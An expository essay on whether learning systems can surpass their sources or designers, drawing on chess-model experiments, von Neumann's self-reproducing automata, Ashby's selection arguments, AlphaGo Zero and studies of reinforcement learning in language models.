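The average reward of a mixture is the average of its sources' rewards, so a model that imitates its sources exactly has a score, R(f̂), equal to the mean of theirs, which can't be higher than the best source's score. If three chess players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a perfect imitator of all three finds it 60% of the time.

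The result changes if the model always plays the most likely move instead of drawing moves at random from its probabilities. Suppose the best move in a position has a probability of 60% and two blunders have 25% and 15%. The model now plays the best move every time, which none of its three sources does. Engineers control this with a setting called temperature. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the three moves get 81%, 14% and 5%, and near zero the most likely move gets almost all the probability. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, low temperatures let a model outperform its best source exactly when always choosing the most likely answer would outperform it.

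To predict people well, the model has to learn when they make mistakes, but it need not make those mistakes itself. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about machinery that predicts human errors.

Choosing the most likely answer amounts to taking a vote among the sources. When there are many possible answers, the right one needs only more votes than any other, not the majority required in Condorcet's vote. Sources that are right 30% of the time are good enough if their mistakes are spread across many answers. But the method makes results worse when too many sources make the same mistake. If 40% of players find the best move and 45% choose the same tempting but bad one, a model that always plays the most likely move will make that mistake every time.

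A model can outperform its source even when it learns from only one expert. Zhang and colleagues considered an expert who usually gives the best answer and sometimes a random one. Because the best answer is always the most likely, the model learns to give it every time and so outperforms the expert. It also exceeds the best-of-each level, which is the same as the expert's own level when there is only one expert. Psychologists had long known of a similar effect. A simple formula fitted to an expert's past judgements often predicts outcomes better than the expert, because it applies the expert's own rules consistently.

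They also proved a result for specialists. Suppose there are three experts and every question has four possible answers. Each expert is always right in one field and guesses in the other two, and the test covers all three fields equally. Each expert scores 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4, which is one half. On any question, the pooled probability of the right answer is also one half, while each wrong answer gets one sixth. The most likely answer is therefore always right, and a model that picks it scores 100%, the best-of-each level.

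### The chess experiment

The first demonstration of transcendence, in this sense, used about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. They gave the models only the text of the games, without the rules or a view of the board. They then calculated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

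At a temperature close to zero, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed their caps. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the points, so the model with the 1000 cap became much stronger than its best source. Most games on Lichess are fast, though, so some of the errors the model avoided may have come from haste, and its sources might have avoided them too with an hour per game.

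The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, and by more than five in some. The model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits a familiar pattern among weak players, who play reasonable moves for a while and then lose the game with one bad one. Different players blunder in different positions, so a vote removes most of these mistakes.

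The model with a cap of 1500 did not pass its cap, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity. They measured how widely players' choices spread in common positions and found less spread in the data with higher caps. On this account, a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 2000 player differs from a 1500 player largely by having knowledge that nobody at 1500 has, which voting cannot recover.

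This is plausible but not established. The comparison could cover only common positions, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, and it included only three caps. Both successful models also levelled off at around 1500, and a small network that isn't shown the board may be unable to play much better than that, whatever data it is trained on.

In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model four times as large on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. When it always played the legal move it considered most likely, it reached 1837 on an engine's rating scale, which does not convert directly into Lichess ratings. The training data had no maximum player rating, so this result cannot count as transcendence. Further training on games by players rated 2200 or more raised the model's rating to 1890, which suggests that the quality of the sources still matters even after choosing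 the most likely move has filtered out the players' occasional mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues cautioned that removing errors in this way gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

### Three ways to pass one's sources

Removing errors is only one route. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguished three and gave the condition that each depends on:

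- **Denoising** works when many sources address the same questions and their errors are uncorrelated.
- **Selection** works when sources know different things and each of them writes more about what they know.
- **Generalization** works when the model can combine facts from different sources to answer questions that none of them could.

They tested all three on invented facts about fictional people and places, so no model could have seen the facts before. Each simulated expert held a mix of true and false beliefs and wrote short paragraphs about them. Language models were then trained on these paragraphs.

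In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had mistaken beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most likely answer. It could do this because about 20 experts agree on the truth about any given fact, while the other 80 hold differing mistaken beliefs. Its accuracy far exceeded that of the best expert but fell short of the best-of-each level, which was practically 100% because at least one of the 100 experts almost certainly knew each fact. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed near 20%, much as the averaging argument predicts.

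The proof that exact imitation reaches only the average assumes that everyone answers the same questions equally often, so it does not apply to selection. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and right half the time about codes, a cryptographer is the reverse, and a test covers both subjects equally. Each scores 75%. If the lawyer writes 90% of the model's training text about law, and the cryptographer writes 90% of its training text about codes, then a model that copies the mixture exactly is right 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the time, without voting or a low temperature. If both wrote equally about everything, the model would score 75%.

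In the experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, each writing mainly about familiar areas, the models came close to perfect accuracy, which is nearly the best-of-each level. Selection can also work when many people share an error, as long as the people who hold the misconception write about the subject less than those who know better. This condition fails on subjects where confident amateurs write most of the text.

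Generalization is the most interesting of the three for claims about ceilings, because none of the experts knows the answer. Suppose one expert knows which town a singer comes from and another knows who is mayor of that town. Neither can say who is mayor of the singer's home town. Abreu and colleagues gave a model the separate facts and 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer, then asked it two-step questions that required facts from more than one expert.

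The model got 34% right. Simple guessing, such as naming the person or place that most often goes with the second relation, got 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs in varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, naming the town and then the mayor, it got more than 60%. Writing out the step splits a question that nobody could answer into two questions, each of which somebody could answer, so most of that gain comes from selection.

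On these questions the model passed the best-of-each level, since every expert lacked one of the two facts, but it remained well below the community level. The models had learned nearly all the single facts, so a community of experts who could question each other would have answered almost everything. The three routes also leave out what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability found in none of its sources, for example by learning from outcomes instead of examples.

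### Kasparov against the World

Records can be combined without anyone's cooperation, but a group of living people has to agree on a decision by a deadline. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who chose each move by vote. The World had official analysts, chess programs, help from strong grandmasters and about a day and a half for each move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

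*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, uses Kasparov's game against thousands of people as evidence that human minds combine inefficiently. Kasparov won even though his opponents had thousands of times as much brain matter. The reply attributes this to speech, which is a slow and narrow channel between minds compared with the connections between neurons in a single brain.

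The game is weaker evidence against pooling than it first appears, because Kasparov was not on the team. The World could have played better than every one of its members and still lost to him. It seems to have played very well. Later computer analysis proved that the position after its 50th move was a draw with correct play, and Kasparov said no other game had taken him so much effort. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov, another champion, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters.

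The World's main advantage over Karpov's opponents was organisation. People who vote on one move at a time can easily begin one plan and continue with another. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old analyst, kept a tree of the team's ideas and the replies that refuted them, so thousands of people could work on the same analysis without repeating each other. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

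This coordination had a drawback, because voters who all follow one adviser share her mistakes. In the formula above, their correlation rises towards 1 and the crowd's effective size falls towards one person. On move 54 Krush and others on the forum recommended a pawn advance that turned a drawn position into a lost one. Étienne Bacrot, another analyst, had recommended a queen move that would have held the draw, but the voters chose the pawn advance. Four moves later an email mix-up delayed Krush's advice, and the weaker of two moves won by 49% to 44%, though by then the game was probably lost anyway.

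Kasparov, an outsider, beat the World, a community with its tools, records and plenty of time. So a single performer can exceed the community level of a particular group. It is harder to say whether the World played better than its own strongest member would have alone, since none of the grandmasters who helped it played Kasparov separately under the same conditions.

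## Whether a maker can make something more complex than itself

A factory is not part of the cars it makes, so connection and pooling do not settle whether a maker can produce something more complex than itself. Von Neumann took up that question at the end of his 1948 lecture. If machine A can build machine B, it seems that A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment to read it and carry it out. A would then be more complex than B, and in a line of machines that build machines, each should be simpler than the one before.

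Tools fit this expectation. A lathe is more complicated than the screws people cut on it. But kittens grow up to be as complex as their mother, and over long periods evolution has produced organisms more complex than their ancestors. In lectures at the University of Illinois the next year, von Neumann remarked that a person can come to find either view obvious within a minute, although they contradict each other.

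The reasoning resembles Descartes's rule that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. Von Neumann's version is easier to test, because a single design for a machine that builds its equal would refute it.

### A small machine that can imitate any larger one

The English logician Alan Turing had already overturned a similar intuition about calculation in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Each of his machines has a finite number of states and works on a paper tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads one square and follows a table that gives, for every combination of state and symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If squares are either marked or blank, a machine with ten states needs a table of 20 lines, and one with a million states needs two million.

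Turing showed that a single machine can do what any other can, including machines larger than itself, because a machine's table of rules can be written on a tape. His universal machine has the other machine's table on its tape, together with a note of that machine's current state and a copy of its tape. It finds the line of the table that applies, makes the change, updates the note and repeats. A longer table takes longer to search, but the procedure stays the same, so the universal machine needs no extra states to imitate a larger machine. Von Neumann thought this was no more mysterious than being able to use a dictionary and a grammar. In 1962 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a universal machine with only seven states and four symbols.

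A small universal machine imitates a larger one slowly and may need a great deal of tape, so with limited time and tape it may fail at a task that the larger one finishes. With unlimited time and tape, what it can calculate depends only on its instructions. Von Neumann further concluded that some machines are too simple to perform certain operations whatever instructions they get, but that above a definite, finite level of complexity, longer instructions can make up for anything the machine lacks.

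### A machine that builds machines

Turing's machines produce only marks on tape. To get machines that produce machines, von Neumann imagined a reservoir full of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. They included girders, muscles that contract on a signal, devices that weld or cut, and switches much like the threshold units described earlier. A chain of parts can carry a coded description, as a tape does, and he called such a chain an instruction. His design has five steps:

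1. The constructor, A, takes any instruction and builds the machine it describes out of loose parts.
2. The copier, B, takes any instruction and makes a second one exactly like it.
3. The controller, C, first has A build the machine and B copy the instruction. It then inserts the copy into the new machine and cuts the new machine loose.
4. Together, A, B and C form a machine called D.
5. Someone writes an instruction that describes D and inserts it into D. The result is E, which reproduces itself.

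If I(X) is the instruction that describes a machine X, then D with that instruction produces X with the same instruction:

D + I(X) → X + I(X)

X can be any machine that the parts allow, including D itself, which gives D + I(D) → D + I(D).

The design uses E's instruction twice. A reads it and builds what it describes, while B copies it without interpreting it, so I(D) has to describe only D. If the instruction also had to describe itself, it would have to describe that description too, and so on forever.

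Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene five years before biologists learned the structure of DNA. Cells also use their DNA twice, translating it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had thought that chromosomes were both the plan and the builder. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's correction that the code contains only a description of the executive function, "not the function itself".

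### Why the complexity need not fall

Suppose D has 1,000 parts and an instruction uses three parts for every part it describes. Let F be another device with 200 parts. These numbers are invented, and von Neumann guessed that a real design would need millions of parts.

| What the parent does | Parts in parent | Parts in offspring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builds D without copying the instruction | 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000 | 1,000 |
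| Builds D and copies the instruction | 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000 | 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000 |
| Builds D and F and copies the instruction | 1,000 + 3,600 = 4,600 | 1,200 + 3,600 = 4,800 |

People who expect a loss have the first row in mind. The parent needs both a body and an instruction, but the offspring gets only a body, so it can build nothing and the line ends. Copying the instruction removes the loss, because the parent and the offspring then have instructions of the same length. The offspring has more parts than the parent whenever X has more parts than D.

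The third row describes a machine that has made something larger than itself. Its offspring includes F and passes it on, if F doesn't interfere with the rest. But the growth stops after one generation. The offspring has 4,800 parts, and so do all its descendants unless their instructions change.

Von Neumann considered what happens if one element changes at random. A change to A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly, and a change to their descriptions in the instruction will usually make its offspring sterile. But a change to the description of F leaves the machinery of reproduction intact. The offspring then has a different device, F′, and so do its own offspring, because B copies the altered instruction. If F′ has more parts than F, the line has become more complex, and later changes can make it more complex still.

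A scratch on F itself would not pass to the offspring, because the copier reads only the instruction. A machine that reproduced by inspecting its own body would be harder to design. Von Neumann worried that probing a working machine with signals would activate it and change what was being copied, whereas an instruction does not change while the copier reads it.

### A threshold of complexity

Von Neumann concluded from this that machines below a minimum level of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so. In Illinois he called the process above this threshold potentially "explosive", since each machine could make others with greater powers than its own.

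Von Neumann's construction shows that one fairly complicated design escapes degeneration, but not that everything simpler must degenerate. Growing crystals are a problem for that second claim, since they make more of themselves and are far simpler than D. He knew this, and suggested counting something as self-reproducing only if it can also pass on mutations.

Later researchers looked for a definition of self-reproduction that would exclude trivial cases. McMullin's *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* traces how these attempts failed. Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's unfinished work on the subject, gave the example of a grid on which any cell next to a lit cell lights up. Each lit cell "reproduces", but only trivially. In 1970 Burks proposed that a self-reproducing machine must also be able to compute as a Turing machine does. Three years later Gabor Herman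 met that requirement with another trivial case, in which cells spread like a crystal and also contained the working part of a universal computer. In 1984 Christopher Langton proposed that the machine must copy its description and decode it in separate processes, but a small loop of his own design does both and still seems trivial.

McMullin's explanation is that von Neumann's real problem was how machines could make more complex machines in a general and open-ended way, not how they could copy themselves. A solution would be a large family of machines, from simple to very complex, in which mutations lead from any one to any other. Each machine should also be able to reproduce, which is one of the things natural selection requires. Von Neumann's design provides such a family, since A, B and C can stay the same while F varies without limit. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history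 of self-reproducing machines, similarly concludes that he wanted machines that could do useful tasks besides reproducing, and could evolve to do more complex ones.

This reading fits what von Neumann wrote better than the search for a definition of self-copying does. His puzzle was about complexity, and a crystal that makes more crystal doesn't help solve it. But a family of possible machines connected by mutations shows only where a line of descent could go. When von Neumann returned to evolution in the early 1950s, he wrote that the question needed to be formulated more clearly, particularly what "efficiency" meant, and he never completed that work.

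### Generation rank

As Menezes and Kabamba (2008), in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, point out, von Neumann defined neither complexity nor degeneracy, and he never calculated his threshold. Their report, on how to start a colony of self-reproducing robots in space, uses a theory meant to fill this gap. The theory starts with a set of machines M, a set of resources R, and a function G, where G(x, r) is whatever machine x makes from resource r. It then sorts the machines into nested sets:

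- M₀ contains all the machines.
- Mᵢ₊₁ contains every machine that can make some machine in Mᵢ.

A machine's generation rank is the number of the last set it belongs to. If the sets stop shrinking at some number ρ, every machine that remains has full rank, ρ.

Suppose there are four machines. A drill makes only holes, a lathe can make drills, a plant can make lathes, and a fourth machine, E, can make another E. The drill has rank 0, the lathe 1 and the plant 2. E belongs to every set, and the sets stop shrinking at M₃, so E has the full rank, ρ, which is 3 here. Below full rank, offspring always have a lower rank than their parent. If the lathe could make another machine of rank 1, for example, the lathe would belong to M₂ and have at least rank 2. A machine with full rank can always make another with full rank, so ρ is the threshold at which degeneration can stop.

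This defines one meaning of "degenerate" exactly, but rank measures how long a line of machines can continue, not how complex the machines are. Without the plant on the list, E's rank would be 2 instead of 3, although E would be no different. A machine that makes crude copies of itself ranks higher than a factory whose supercomputers build nothing. Since no offspring can exceed full rank, the theory also cannot describe the growth that McMullin considers the real problem.

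Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, derive two further thresholds that are more closely related to complexity. One is the least information needed to specify a machine whose descendants do not degenerate, and the other is the length of its shortest description in a given language. They also simulated a robot arm that assembles another arm by picking up and placing its components. Small placement errors grew from one generation to the next until an arm could no longer reproduce. When the arms could sense and correct their errors, reproduction continued. So even a machine with a perfect plan can have worse and worse descendants if its work is inaccurate, a possibility that von Neumann's idealised parts leave out.

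### Where the instruction comes from

Von Neumann conceded the obvious objection that the extra complexity came from the instruction. He wrote that a larger product presumably needs a still larger instruction, so the process has to take in an object whose size depends on the product's. He also found the copier's output unsurprising, because a copier can produce something large only if it first receives something equally large.

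How much this concession matters depends on how we measure complexity. If we count parts, the parent in the third row of the table is still simpler than its offspring, even with its instruction included. The objection is stronger if an object's complexity is the length of its shortest complete description. Anyone who knew the parent completely could work out what it would build, so the offspring contains almost no information that the parent lacked. A later section covers what such information bounds rule out.

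An instruction can also be much shorter than a list of the product's parts. "Repeat this a million times" is a short phrase, and the Game of Life fills a large grid with patterns from a two-sentence rule. Von Neumann suspected that genes contain only "general pointers, general cues" instead of complete descriptions, and the human brain supports his view. It has about 86 billion neurons and very roughly 100 trillion connections between them. Identifying one neuron takes 37 binary digits, so a list of where each connection leads would fill more than 400,000 gigabytes. The human genome holds less than one gigabyte, so growth and experience have to determine the details it leaves out.

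This leaves open who or what wrote the instruction. Von Neumann wrote it himself in his lecture, so a defender of the ceiling claim can say that E only shows what a mathematician can design. For organisms, the usual answer is that random variation supplies new instructions, a process the next section discusses.

### More complex is not the same as more able

In his Illinois lectures, von Neumann said that by "complication" he meant how involved an object's operations are, not how involved the object itself is. But his construction guarantees only more parts, and more parts can make a machine worse. For example, the three-unit network that computes "exactly one" would never fire if it had a fourth unit that was always on and inhibited the output. Conversely, Kepler's ellipses were simpler than the elaborate combinations of circles they replaced, and they predicted the planets' motions better.

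The construction still weakens the ceiling claim about ability, because one argument for that claim was that a component can contribute only capacities it already has. Let F be a device that plays chess. Neither D nor a chain of parts that describes F can play chess, but together they produce a machine that can.

The person who writes the instruction must know the rules of chess and have some way to judge a position, but does not need to play as well as F. Someone can write "examine every sequence of six moves" in a few seconds. With 30 possible moves in each position, this means 729 million sequences, which no human player could examine during a game.

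The difference between complexity and ability matters more when no one designs the changes. If a copier accidentally copies part of an instruction twice, the instruction gets longer, and the machines built from it may be larger. But the copier cannot test whether those machines are any better, and von Neumann expected most random changes to be lethal.

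## How trial and selection by results carry a system past its designer

Selection by results means producing variants, testing them against the world or a rule, and keeping those that do better. Von Neumann's copier lacks such a test. The designer of a selection process has to know what counts as success but doesn't need to know how to achieve it.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Doubts about whether a machine can go beyond its instructions are older than working computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

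Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that Lovelace was describing one machine, and that her evidence did not rule out a machine that could learn. He also considered a variant of her remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. The variant falsely assumes that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, a programmer who types in the rules of the Game of Life still has to run the R pentomino to learn what it does.

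Surprising behaviour doesn't show that a machine is capable, since a faulty machine is surprising too. Turing gave a better answer at the end of the paper, where he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. The teacher would often have little idea what was happening inside it. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds a weakness can think of a change that might fix it.

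### Can a chess machine outplay its designer?

A 1950 passage that Scientific American reprinted as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* suggests that a chess machine might well defeat the person who wrote its program. One way to do this is to look further ahead than the designer can. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a machine could instead win with a better strategy, without searching deeper.

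Suppose the designer knows five strategies and builds a machine that chooses among them. Even if it always chooses correctly, it can do no better than the best of the five. To do better, it needs strategies the designer never thought of, and Ashby proposed generating them at random. The machine tries random variations in its play and keeps those that win. Most will be terrible, but nobody has to recognise the good ones in advance.

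When Ashby presented the idea at a conference on cybernetics that year, the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information. The objection seems to defeat the idea, because a string of coin tosses contains no information about chess.

How quickly trial and error succeeds depends on what each test reveals, and randomness only supplies options to test. Suppose a lock has ten switches, each up or down, and opens for only one of the 1,024 possible settings. Someone who sets the switches by tossing coins learns nothing, even after a million tosses, if she never finds out whether the lock has opened. If she tries the handle after each new setting, she will need about 512 tries on average. Going through the settings in order, without tossing coins, would take just as many. If each switch clicks when it reaches the right position, she can open the lock after moving each switch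 once or twice.

Bigelow was right about randomness, but Ashby was still right about the machine, because the information comes from the test. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter in a collection of Ashby's papers, gives much the same account of his conclusion: a machine that learns from experience has two designers, the person who built it and the environment that sends it information. This contradicts the first premise of the ceiling argument, that a system has no source of capacity other than its components.

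Variants can be generated systematically as well as at random. Turing gave the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program that counts up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on its 31st try. Turing thought random guesses had an advantage when a systematic search might begin with a long stretch without solutions.

### Amplifying selection

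Ashby took the idea further in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), which the same collection reprints. He argued that producing ideas is easy. A child doodling symbols could write cos²x + sin²x = 1, and he calculated that the random collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, spell it out more than a hundred thousand times a second. The child is not a mathematician, because he will write cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as readily. In Ashby's view, the child becomes less productive and more selective as he learns mathematics.

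Ashby himself raised the objection that a machine can do no more than its designer, because the designer decides what it will select. He answered with an analogy to power. A medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys could have argued that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal into a furnace keeps a factory running. Energy is conserved, but the stoker's small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal.

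Selection can also work in two stages. Ashby imagined choosing between two plumbers, Brown and Green, and asking a secretary to ring Green. His choice is one bit of selection. The secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can choose a goal from a short list and leave a machine to find an arrangement that meets it from a vast number of possibilities.

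Ashby's plumber example shows less than he wanted, because anyone can look up a number in a directory. It does show that specifying a result can take far less selection than finding it, and people can specify some results that they could not find themselves.

Ashby had already built a small machine of this type, the homeostat, which was meant to keep four needles centred. Whenever the needles drifted, it changed its own settings until they stayed centred, drawing on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers. Ashby had not foreseen which combinations would work.

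The main difficulty is time. If a solution has 1,000 components with 100 possibilities each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no conceivable machine could test them all. If each component can be tested separately, 100,000 tests are enough, which takes just over a day at one test per second. Real problems fall between these extremes. Ashby hoped that social and economic problems would often break into parts, but he did not show that they do. He also gave a lower limit of log₂ N yes-or-no answers for finding one option among N. A search gets close to this limit only if each test is about equally likely to come out either way.

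### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The computer scientist Arthur Samuel soon answered yes to Ashby's question for draughts, a simpler game. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to play better than the person who had written its program. Computers took much longer to do the same in Go, in which two players surround territory with black and white stones, because its positions are hard to judge and there are too many continuations to examine.

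AlphaGo began by imitating human players. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on 30 million positions from strong players' online games until it could predict 57% of the players' moves (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training strengthened the choices that led to wins. The resulting network beat the imitation-only version in 80% of games. With a second network to judge positions and a program to look ahead, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016.

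Because AlphaGo had started from human games, one could still give them the credit. Silver and colleagues removed that possibility in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, knew the rules but had never seen a human game, and it began by playing at random. It improved by repeating a cycle:

1. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 lines of play, using its network's current guesses about which moves are good and who is winning.
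2. It chooses moves this way for both sides until the game ends, and the rules decide who has won.
3. Training brings the network's first guesses closer to the moves that the simulations favoured, and its predictions closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the next round of simulations.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It ran on four specialised chips, while the earlier version used 48. A larger network trained for 40 days then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

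The experiment also bears on Ashby's condition about searching deeper. When it used simulations to look ahead, the 40-day program was rated 5,185. Its network alone, playing its first choice without looking ahead, was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete program that beat Fan Hui. Fan had since joined the research team and co-written the 2017 paper, so the network could probably match the strongest Go player among its designers while searching far less than he did.

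Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about equally strong. Each side wins roughly half the games, so each result carries close to one bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no test. If AlphaGo Zero had started by playing Lee Sedol, it would have lost every game and learned almost nothing from the results.

Go complicates the claim that the information comes from the test. The rules determine who wins every game, and the designers wrote the rules into the program, so everything in the results already followed from what they had supplied. The games revealed consequences that nobody had worked out. Turing made the same point in his answer to Lovelace. A homeostat, by contrast, gets facts from its surroundings that its designer may have been unable to deduce.

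### Whether reinforcement adds new abilities

Engineers now train language models in a related way. The model starts by imitating human text, and at this stage it is called the base model. It then writes several solutions to a problem, and a program marks each final answer right or wrong. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the successful attempts. This method, called reinforcement learning on checkable answers, considerably raises scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes them use old ones more reliably.

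Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k. They let the model attempt a problem k times and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k shows which problems the model can sometimes solve. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one 20% of the time and the other 2%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

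| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model solved occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The researchers compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Other groups had trained the mathematics and programming versions, and the researchers trained the visual reasoning version. The trained models solved more problems when only a few attempts were allowed, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On one set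 of science and mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another of the researchers' own training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, did not take a model beyond what its base model could already do. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

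Lucky guesses could produce the same curves. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems in a school-level set, and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. But they used only two problems to show that the trained model's solutions were likely outputs of the base model.

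The finding matters less for ceilings on capability than it seems. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts does not yet have the capacity to solve it, because it can't do so reliably. It could submit the right answer only if something picked that answer out from the 127 wrong ones. By this measure, raising accuracy from 26% to 42% is a gain in capacity even if every successful solution was already possible. Pass@k also stops being a meaningful ceiling if k is large enough, because even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues point out.

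Reinforcement might fail to add anything new because the usual method compares each attempt with the others on the same problem, so if all of them fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts succeeds only 15% of the time, and at least one of 32 succeeds 48% of the time. Yue and colleagues found that going from eight attempts to 32 during training helped slightly, though the base model still did better in the end. They left open whether much more training would change the result.

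Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tried this in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and took measures to stop its answers from becoming too uniform. Single-attempt scores rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. The trained model also succeeded on some tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was allowed. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the starting model had been weakest. It did not grow on some mathematics tests, which agrees with what Yue and colleagues had found.

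A model may have seen almost anything in its original training, so it is hard to know that an ability is new. Lifan Yuan and colleagues dealt with this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) by inventing functions that rearrange strings of letters and giving them meaningless names. They taught a model what each function did, then hid the definitions and trained the model by reinforcement on problems that applied one function to the result of another. Afterwards it could handle longer chains than any it had practised, with functions it had not practised combining. It solved roughly 30% of problems with three functions and 15% with four, where it had previously solved almost none. Neither practising single functions nor imitating correct solutions to the two-function problems had this effect.

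On short chains, the gap between the two models closed as the researchers allowed more attempts, as in the earlier study, but on long chains it widened. So both sides may be right about their own cases. Reinforcement may mostly sharpen abilities when the problems resemble what the model already does well, and build new ones when the problems require combinations it rarely produces. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. A curriculum moves from easier problems to harder ones, which is one way to ensure that some attempts succeed at every stage.

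All these experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence about the largest ones. They also compare each model with an earlier version of itself rather than with the people it learned from. There is more direct evidence from mathematics about whether models can surpass those people.

### Results that mathematicians had not reached

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only very slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

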